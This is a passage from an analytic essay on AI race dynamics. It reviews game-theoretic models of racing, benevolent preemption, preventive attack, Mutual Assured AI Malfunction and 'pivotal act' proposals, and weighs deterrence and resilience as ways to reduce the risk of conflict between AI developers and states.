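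Another of their examples shows that racing can be rational even when a rival will probably hold back. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build, because it is only 80% confident of Chinese restraint and would need to be 90% confident to hold back. But if war and domestic tyranny raised the total risk of building from 10% to 30%, 70% confidence would be enough. A government that studies its rival closely but barely studies the dangers of its own project may therefore decide wrongly.

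*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model varies both the winner's advantage and how reliably a lead in capability brings victory, rather than assuming that the leader wins everything.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker result. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to the leader. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

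Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however severe the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 8 to deploy, and is worth 20 if it works, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect −12 and the follower −20, so both players would rather lead, even though the leader expects to be worse off than if AGI had never been deployed. Tan calls the range of values for a working system in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10 to 35, but if each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, it runs from 10 to 260. A worse potential catastrophe therefore widens the range in which rational players deploy a system they expect to harm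 them.

The algebra is correct, but the follower's payoff assumes that the other player deploys, so the comparison omits the outcome in which nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, waiting becomes more attractive, and the trust threshold is (π*V* − *I*) ÷ ((1 − π)*D*). In the example this is 8/20, or 40%. When the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, it is 4%. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to justify, as in the RAND model, and Tan's opposite conclusion holds only if the rival is certain to deploy.

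Tan acknowledges this difference, writing that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one and treat the opponent's acceleration as the default. Managers may sometimes face that situation, but one who is 78% sure of a rival's restraint does not. The danger is that frightened managers will convince themselves that they do. Once they assume the worst about Birch, as offensive realists recommend, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects their calculations, and they have no reason left to slow down.

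The result also depends on the winner-takes-all prize. If the follower received half the value of a safe system, neither player would have a reason to go first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize and imposing financial penalties for unsafe deployment, and expects that a minor disaster that only frightened everyone would help little.

### Benevolent preemption

So far both players have been equally safe. Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Its advantage from leading is then

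π(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, and the behaviour it produces benevolent preemption. The catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and it gives the developer a reason to go faster. If Alder's managers think their system has an 80% chance of being safe and Birch's has 70%, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 10. That is more than the cost of deploying, so Alder would go first even if its system had no commercial value. If the loss would be 1,000, the premium is 100. The developers who most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals.

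Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by the shortcomings of whoever else might build it. OpenAI's founders thought much the same about DeepMind. Every developer can believe it is safer than all the others, though at most one can be right. If Birch rates itself at 80% and Alder at 70%, it has a premium of 10, as Alder does. Alder hurries to protect the world from Birch, and Birch takes the hurry as proof that Alder cuts corners. Both companies are sincere, but learning this about each other would not slow either down, because each would still believe it was the safer one.

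The developer that acts first is also likely to have overrated its own safety. If five companies have equally safe systems, but their managers all misjudge that safety a little, some too high and some too low, the company that rates itself highest has the largest premium and is least willing to wait. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, so the group acts too often.

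Benevolent preemption is sometimes rational. If Birch were certain to deploy a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Alder could deploy one with a 20% chance in its place, everyone would be safer if Alder went first. But on safety grounds alone, Alder should go first only if the chance that Birch will deploy is above two thirds. If Alder is 78% sure that Birch will hold back, waiting carries a 6.6% risk of catastrophe (22% × 30%), while going first carries a 20% risk.

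Hurrying can also destroy the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time τ according to π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If twelve months of research gives Alder an 80% chance of a safe system, eight months gives it 66%. Suppose Birch's chance is 70%. Alder starts with a ten-point lead, but if it cuts four months of research to deploy first, it ends up with the more dangerous system. Alder's managers should therefore compare the system they would deploy in a hurry with the one Birch would deploy if nobody rushed it.

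The formula gives a negative premium for developers that are less safe than their rivals, so the same concern for humanity should make them slow down and let the safer company lead. Developers that invoke benevolent preemption could say in advance what evidence about a rival's safety would persuade them to stand aside. If no evidence would, safety probably isn't their reason for racing.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

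Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can have different effects from uncertainty about its intentions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may be safer when they know less. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level and causes a disaster otherwise.

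A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe one. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. With μ set at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
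|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's have little reason to cut safety. Each already has an even chance of winning, and a small cut would make every win more dangerous while only slightly raising that chance. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when both teams are weak. When both teams know both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams, because each can see that a small cut in safety would decide it.

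This result doesn't extend to openness between AI developers about their intentions, because the model assumes that every team has the same motives and knows that the others share them. If Birch convinced Alder that it would be content to come second, that would lower enmity, which makes the race safer. Publishing a capability score that puts Birch just behind Alder could make the race more dangerous.

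Even the finding about capability assumes that the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. In their model, a state's probability of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how steeply. As *m* grows without limit, their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. When *m* is lower, knowing everyone's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and those that are close gain less by cutting corners.

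In their main numerical example, the switch comes when *m* is 6. At that value, a lead of half a point on a capability scale that runs to 1.44 wins about 95% of the time. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous if a modest lead almost guarantees victory, and people who expect AI to work that way should be the most cautious about publicising how close a race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of every combination of knowledge and distance in their model. Sputnik publicly showed a small Soviet lead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and no rival sped up. In the "missile gap" scare, secrecy did lead a rival to speed up. The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to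 fit, and South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons for not building a bomb.

In another version of the model, the loser's technology can still cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution, but its safety depends partly on the other's caution, so both invest less in safety. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner's technology is dangerous, because developers that come second usually keep their models.

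### Frustrated laggards

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each team chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

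A state that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win with some luck, it gambles, since waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and would take fewer risks. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. A government that wants to widen its lead for the sake of safety would therefore need to know how desperate its rival is, which is hard to judge from outside.

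Their other main finding is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, and neither does so if the chance is above about 20%. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they had not been using. Further improvements after that do reduce the danger. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger immediately.

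In this model, a leader sometimes deploys early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, which is benevolent preemption. Stafford and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. This removes this motive for deploying early, but their two main findings still hold, as they do with more than two states. The figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium, the safest pattern of behaviour that neither state would want to abandon on its own, and real rivals might do worse.

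*The IAEA Solution* uses a similar model to examine whether a leader could persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for winning is large, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is the right size.

### Changing the assumptions

In the three models that vary enmity, those of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford, more enmity raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. The models treat luck, time and learning differently, so their agreement is some evidence for the result. But each defines enmity as how much a player minds losing, and it would be odd if players who minded more took fewer risks. A larger prize for coming first also encourages racing in the RAND model and in Tan's. By contrast, information about capabilities can help or harm, depending on how decisive a small lead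 is, and the claim that the prospect of catastrophe doesn't deter racing no longer holds once a rival might hold back.

None of the race models in this section shows a player misreading another's intentions. Armstrong and Emery-Xu make capabilities uncertain, Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the situation the same way, and Katzke and Futerman don't specify the level of trust. Tan lets a developer believe it is safer than its rival but doesn't examine whether that belief is correct. Alder's managers can learn from the models how much trust they need, but they still have to work out from the evidence how much Birch deserves.

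Most of the models also have only two players, and adding more makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose Alder has three rivals, each with an independent 78% chance of holding back, and Alder would regret its own restraint if any of them raced. The chance that all three hold back is 0.78³, or about 47%. That is below even the 50% threshold of the original stag hunt, so Alder races although it thinks each rival will probably hold back. To reach a threshold of 92%, Alder would have to be about 97% sure of each one.

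## When could fear of a rival lead to an unnecessary attack?

A government that expects a rival to race could also try to stop it by force, for either of two reasons. It may be wrong about what the rival intends, in which case it would call off the attack if it learned the truth. Or it may understand the rival's current intentions but attack because it can't rely on how the rival will behave once it is stronger.

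### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how fear alone can cause an attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to fire, and the burglar can see that too. Schelling wanted to know when such reasoning could lead to an attack even though the initial temptation to strike first was too weak to cause one by itself.

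Suppose Alder and Birch are in rival countries, and their governments now make the decisions. Each government knows its own temperament but not the other's. Both know how common each temperament is:

| Temperament | Share of governments | Strikes if it puts the chance of a rival strike at |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | Any level |
| Very nervous | 15% | 10% or more |
| Nervous | 20% | 25% or more |
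| Calm | 55% | 40% or more |

A calm government expects to lose 4 if it strikes, 10 if it waits and the rival strikes, and nothing if neither side strikes. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of a rival strike is below 4/10.

Aggressive governments strike whatever happens, so every government must put the chance of a rival strike at 10% or more. That chance makes the very nervous governments strike, which raises it to 25%. The nervous governments foresee this and strike too, raising it to 45%, at which point even calm governments strike. Nine in ten of these governments would have kept the peace if they had been sure their rival would. If the very nervous governments had held out until the chance was 15%, only the aggressive ones would have struck.

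During a crisis, ordinary precautions can cause fear because they can look like preparations for an attack. Birch's government, expecting sabotage, might move its best researchers to a military base and put its cyber forces on alert. A government planning an attack would do the same to protect itself from retaliation. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, even if AI had improved the odds of success. He sees more danger in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

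With AI, the first move could also be the hasty release of an unsafe system, as in Tan's model. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* predicts that frightened governments will make this move. The same chain of reasoning could lead them to it, but Schelling's householder survives if he shoots first, whereas a government that releases a system it can't control may not.

### When the truth would not help

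Two governments that would attack only out of fear would not strike if both could prove they were calm. Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why some wars would happen even without such fear. War is wasteful, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational governments may miss it because each has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to bluff. They may also see the settlement but be unable to reach it because of the commitment problem, in which a government that will grow stronger can't bind itself not to exploit that strength, so its rival can't trust it to keep the settlement.

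Suppose the two governments value everything in dispute between them at 100, of which 10 is at stake this year and 90 in the years after. Alder's government would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War now is therefore worth 50 to Alder's government and 30 to Birch's, so both would do better with a permanent 55–45 split. But Birch is a year away from a system that would cut Alder's chance of victory to 10%. Birch's government could then expect 71 from fighting over the remaining 90, but only about 40 from keeping to the deal. Alder's government would have to accept whatever Birch's chose to leave it. It can therefore count on at most this year's 10 from peace, which is less than the 50 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

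Alder has a reason to attack even if Birch's leaders sincerely intend to keep their promise and Alder's leaders believe them, because Birch's leaders can't prevent themselves or their successors from breaking it when that would benefit them. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power. If the chance of an Alder victory fell only to 58% and stayed there, Alder's government could get as much as 52 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

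An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could very quickly give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which would be about as large a shift in power as there could be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is most plausible if the leading state will not or cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate the others. Fear of a similar shift led the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, to suggest in the late 1940s threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had an atomic bomb.

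An attack of this kind may be terrible. The attacker is right about the rival's intentions but may be wrong about its power. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons programmes that American inspectors later found Iraq had largely abandoned. Saddam Hussein had left it unclear whether they still existed, partly to deter Iran. If superintelligence turned out to give its owner no decisive advantage, an attack to prevent a rival from building it would be just as unnecessary.

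### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They argue that a state making a hurried bid for dominance through AI may lose control of its system, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals have reason to stop it in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. A state that knows this should not make the bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

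Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after missiles have landed or are on their way, so it has little doubt about what its rival has done. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it has to act before the rival finishes a project, so it must judge how far the project has come and what it is for. Waiting too long may mean sabotage no longer works, but a government that strikes too early may attack a company that was building an improved AI office assistant.

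Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any given year that Birch is making a bid for dominance. Alder's spies would recognise a real bid 90% of the time, but in 10% of the years without a bid they would mistake ordinary work for one. Real bids would then cause an alarm in 4.5% of years and ordinary work in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false. If Birch made no bid for ten years, there would still be a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. These figures are invented, but when real bids are rare enough, most alarms will be false because there are so many more years without a bid in which spies can make a mistake.

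False alarms also weaken deterrence. A threat works only if those who comply are safe from it, and a developer that expects sabotage whatever it does has less reason to hold back. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that attacks on a rival's military AI could persuade it that the attacker is preparing for war.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise much of this. They list monitoring rival projects and choosing thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. Their remedies include transparency into data centres, which would reduce false alarms, and escalation ladders that each side explains in advance. If a government began with a warning and moved to minor sabotage only if the rival ignored it, the rival would have time to show that the alarm was false. They also want data centres built far from cities,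 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but doubts that the threat would be credible, that intelligence about rivals would be reliable enough, or that anyone could say clearly what would trigger an attack. The trigger is especially hard to define because AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. Anthropic's models already do a growing share of this research, so a ban on AI building AI would give a rival grounds to attack today. A ban on superintelligence might not give it grounds until it was too late. Mueller adds that an explicit red line makes a threat more believable but also lets the rival see how close it can safely go.

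The threat of mutual sabotage may also fail to prevent an attack because the two sides have different amounts to lose. Mueller and two colleagues at RAND have compared a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook for the opponent's queen. The threat might restrain the leader, which has the more valuable project, while encouraging the laggard to attack. It may not restrain even the leader. American AI development is spread across several private companies and many sites, and Mueller thinks Washington would struggle to make it vulnerable enough for the threat to work, even if it wanted to.

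Supporters of MAIM can reply that uncertainty also deters. A government considering a bid for dominance doesn't know whether its rivals would attack, and it could lose an enormous investment if they did. This reply has some force, although losing data centres is much less frightening than losing cities. Supporters can also point out that the alternative to MAIM may be an unrestrained race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in such a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also think that carefully designed deterrence might be part of a better policy.

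Governments might carry out sabotage as well as threaten it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to produce restraint. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play differs from that of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which repetition could sustain restraint. When Root includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible, which is consistent with the RAND model's results on catastrophe.

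### Safety groups that plan to stop everyone else

A private developer could also provoke an attack by acting out of concern for safety. Some researchers have hoped that the first group to build a powerful and controllable AI would use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such a step a "pivotal act". His usual example was a system that destroys the world's advanced chips, though he said this was not his actual plan.

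In an April 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to plans to shut down all other AI projects by force. He argued that a group with such a plan makes itself a threat to everyone else, including governments, and gives them a reason to race against it or stop it. The plan also damages trust inside the group, because colleagues willing to impose their will on the world may start to wonder what they would do to one another. Critch preferred that developers help convince outsiders of the danger, so that many institutions could impose limits openly.

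The plan resembles benevolent preemption, but the developer would disable its rivals as well as get ahead of them. Critch's argument also shows that better information does not always calm a rival. If Birch's managers discovered such a plan at Alder, they would be right to feel threatened, because Alder would intend to end their business by force. They might still be wrong to think that Alder wanted to rule the world. Their government would also learn that a private company expected to be able to act inside its territory without permission. Even if its further aims were modest, Alder would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage to carry out the plan.

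In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act was necessary. He said restraint by the leading group would not save anyone, because about two years after one group could destroy the world, five others could too. On this view, a safety group can't avoid the problem by being less threatening, since someone has to stop the other projects before one of them causes a catastrophe. He had little hope that governments would act in time.

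The disagreement is mostly about whether institutions can impose limits soon enough. If they can't, Critch's alternative may fail, but a secret plan would still have the problem he identified, that a government might discover it and attack before the group was ready. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called instead for an international ban on large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A public rule is less alarming than a private plan because developers know how to avoid being attacked. A country that hadn't agreed to the ban would probably see little difference between an airstrike to enforce it and an ordinary attack.

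### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most systematic estimate comes from RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. Their 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that make preventive attacks more or less tempting. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack to keep that monopoly than its rivals are to attack to prevent it.

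This finding reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate laggard bombs the leader's data centres. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival over something that might never happen. The owner of a working AGI would know what it could do, and might believe it could now attack with fewer losses. If so, states have reason to fear a rival's success even if the rival has peaceful intentions while building the system.

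Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect restraint. In the earlier example, Alder's government attacked because the damage it would suffer from war was only 10. If nuclear retaliation raised the damage to each side to 60, an attack this year would be worth nothing to Alder's government, so it would do better to keep the peace. The promise by Birch's government would also become more believable, because fighting next year would be worth only 21 to it, about half of what it would get by keeping the deal. But this works only if Alder's nuclear forces can survive whatever Birch's new system makes possible.

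Fearon thinks a nuclear power that came second in AI could still deter its rival, so neither panic nor a preventive attack would make sense. On this view, a disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could multiply decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or decide where to send its forces by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict from afar. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

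Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them. Still, they give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

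The nuclear record also suggests restraint between great powers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do. China may also not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies do the pioneering work, then steal the results and hope to put them to better use. In that case, they would want the American laboratories to keep running.

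Some of this reassurance may not last. Leaders who talk about AI as Bessent did in September 2026 are unlikely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could be fought over for other reasons. Fearon is confident about nuclear deterrence, but he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island.

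Beliefs about AI may matter more than its real power. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are among the few things that might catch a false alarm. The participants were not heads of government in a real crisis, but they all faced the same scenario, and some reached more dangerous conclusions because of a belief that nobody could yet test.

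Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that government advisers who explain how powerful AI may become may make leaders more willing to attack, while staying quiet will leave leaders unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do, though he notes that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Hu Xijin's reaction to the think tank report on striking Chinese data centres showed that talk of attack can also frighten a rival.

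Low estimates of the chance of war apply less to small acts of sabotage. Mueller points out that an attempt with little chance of success may still be tempting if there is almost nothing to lose by trying, and that the threat of retaliation does little to deter a government that expects to remain anonymous. Such sabotage could set off a cycle of mutual fear. Fearon notes that because hacking is now constant, the owners of a military system that fails may not know whether to blame an enemy or themselves. He thinks this could make governments more cautious about starting a complicated operation. But if a programming error caused Birch's training run to collapse during a crisis, its government might conclude that Alder's government had already attacked.

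### Lowering the stakes of coming second

If the belief that the winner takes everything makes an attack tempting, a government could try to make second place more bearable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this for the United States. The name recalls the Cold War idea of riding out a first strike. Once both superpowers had submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate, neither needed to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country gets to AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

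Resilience would weaken both causes of attack. In the example of reciprocal fear, a calm government struck when it put the chance of a rival strike at 40%, because it expected to lose 10 if it waited and the rival attacked. If backup data centres and stronger networks reduced that loss to 5, it would wait until the chance reached 80%. The chain would then stop at 45%, even if the more nervous governments behaved as before. Countermeasures would also ease the commitment problem without requiring anyone to trust the leading state's promises of restraint, since a government that could still defend itself next year would have less reason to fight this year.

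Most of these measures threaten nobody. A spare power supply can't be used to attack a neighbour, and Mueller thinks the ability to trace a cyberattack to its source is almost purely beneficial. Some countermeasures, particularly in computer security, would be harder to tell from offensive weapons. Resilience is also expensive, and private companies may resist paying for it up front. Even then, an attacker can look for whichever weak point remains.

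Rideout also conflicts with MAIM. Data centres that can survive sabotage protect their owner from an unnecessary attack, but they also protect an owner that really is making a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rivals, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be hard to disrupt. Mueller acknowledged in his earlier chapter that no state can maximise both protection and the reassurance that comes from being vulnerable. The choice depends partly on whether false alarms are more likely than real bids for dominance, in which case resilience is the better policy. Resilience offers much less protection if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, because a country that could withstand its rival's weapons might still be defenceless against a system that neither country controlled.

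## What if the rival really is dangerous?

Sturdier data centres protect a country whatever its rival wants, but reassurance works only on a rival that is afraid. If Birch's managers mean to dominate everyone else, the reassurance that follows from the spiral model would be a mistake, because each month Alder spends trying to calm them gives them another month to get ahead.

### Rivals that want to dominate

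The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, and everyone knew this, no state would feel the fear that drives a security dilemma or have a reason to arm. He thought that scholars who traced conflict to the search for security alone had imagined a world full of policemen with no robbers. In his view, real states arm because some of their neighbours are predatory, and a state that arms against such a neighbour has understood its intent correctly.

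But a company can fear a rival that isn't dangerous. Alder's managers put the chance that Birch is reckless at only 22%, yet that led a careful company to race if being the only one to hold back would hurt it enough. Schweller is right that such suspicions would make little sense if no predators existed, but this doesn't show that any particular rival is one.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even states that want only to survive have reason to be aggressive. In his view, the safest position is to be the only great power, so a state should take as much power as it can get. He thought no state could dominate the whole world, because armies struggle to cross oceans and nuclear powers can retaliate. A superintelligence might remove both obstacles, which would make his theory more alarming for AI than for the conventional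 armies he mostly wrote about.

But his theory applies equally to the United States. If he is right, Chinese planners should expect Washington to exploit a decisive strategic advantage, whatever Americans say about their values. Defensive realists reply that too much power makes a state less safe, because other states unite against it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for winning the AI race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring such a large military advantage that a lead of months could be decisive, and he didn't want the Chinese Communist Party to have it. He doubted that a treaty would hold, since either side could break it and win before the other reacted. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead so it could pause to work on safety problems and offer China terms from a position of strength.

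Amodei's position in 2026 is similar, although he wants AI companies to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He added that if those projects escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

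An authoritarian state isn't necessarily aggressive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, points out that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, and that he himself expects the Chinese to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Such repression would be a good reason to oppose the Chinese government, but it is weak evidence that China would attack other countries. Amodei could reply that the commitment problem is worse with an autocracy, because a ruler who faces no elections or independent courts can break promises more easily.

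Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks what it would mean for China to lead in AI. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. A lead would be dangerous only if it gave one side a lasting ability that the other couldn't counter. He also points out that Amodei assumes the Chinese government will be able to control its AI, despite fearing that AI will escape human control.

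Much of the American case for winning would look aggressive from Beijing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Amodei advocated in January 2026 using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official would be right to see this as a threat to the government. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a May 2026 paper, argues that democracies must lead. The paper's bad scenario is one in which China merely stays neck and neck with the United States, according to ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article that attacks the paper. If Washington treats equality as defeat, China can't reassure it without accepting inferiority. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics says China might then move against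 Taiwan or disrupt American AI development.

The public evidence doesn't show that Beijing is racing for world domination. Even if it did, a rival that wants to dominate may also be afraid, and threats could make it more dangerous.

### Companies that would race anyway

Many AI companies would hurry even if they feared nobody. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Suppose each month of testing costs Alder $1 billion in lost sales. The first month saves the company an expected $6 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and each later month saves half as much as the one before. Alder stops after three months, because a fourth would save only $750 million. If the total harm to society is ten times the part that Alder pays for, Alder should test for six months. None of these figures depend on what Birch does, so a promise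 from Birch would not change Alder's decision.

The desire for prestige can have the same effect. Only one team can be the first to build a superintelligence, and a scientist who wants that place in history won't slow down after learning that a rival is harmless. For anyone who mainly wants customers or fame, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival's promise to delay is just a chance to get ahead.

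The development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows how a deadline can cut testing short. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Assurances from a foreign rival wouldn't have moved that deadline.

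The commercial objection is strong for companies but weaker for governments. Google declared its "code red" to protect its business, and OpenAI posed no military threat to it. But a government can correct for commercial haste. If it made Alder pay for all the harm its models caused, Alder would test for six months even if it didn't trust Birch. A government may hesitate to do this partly because it fears a foreign rival.

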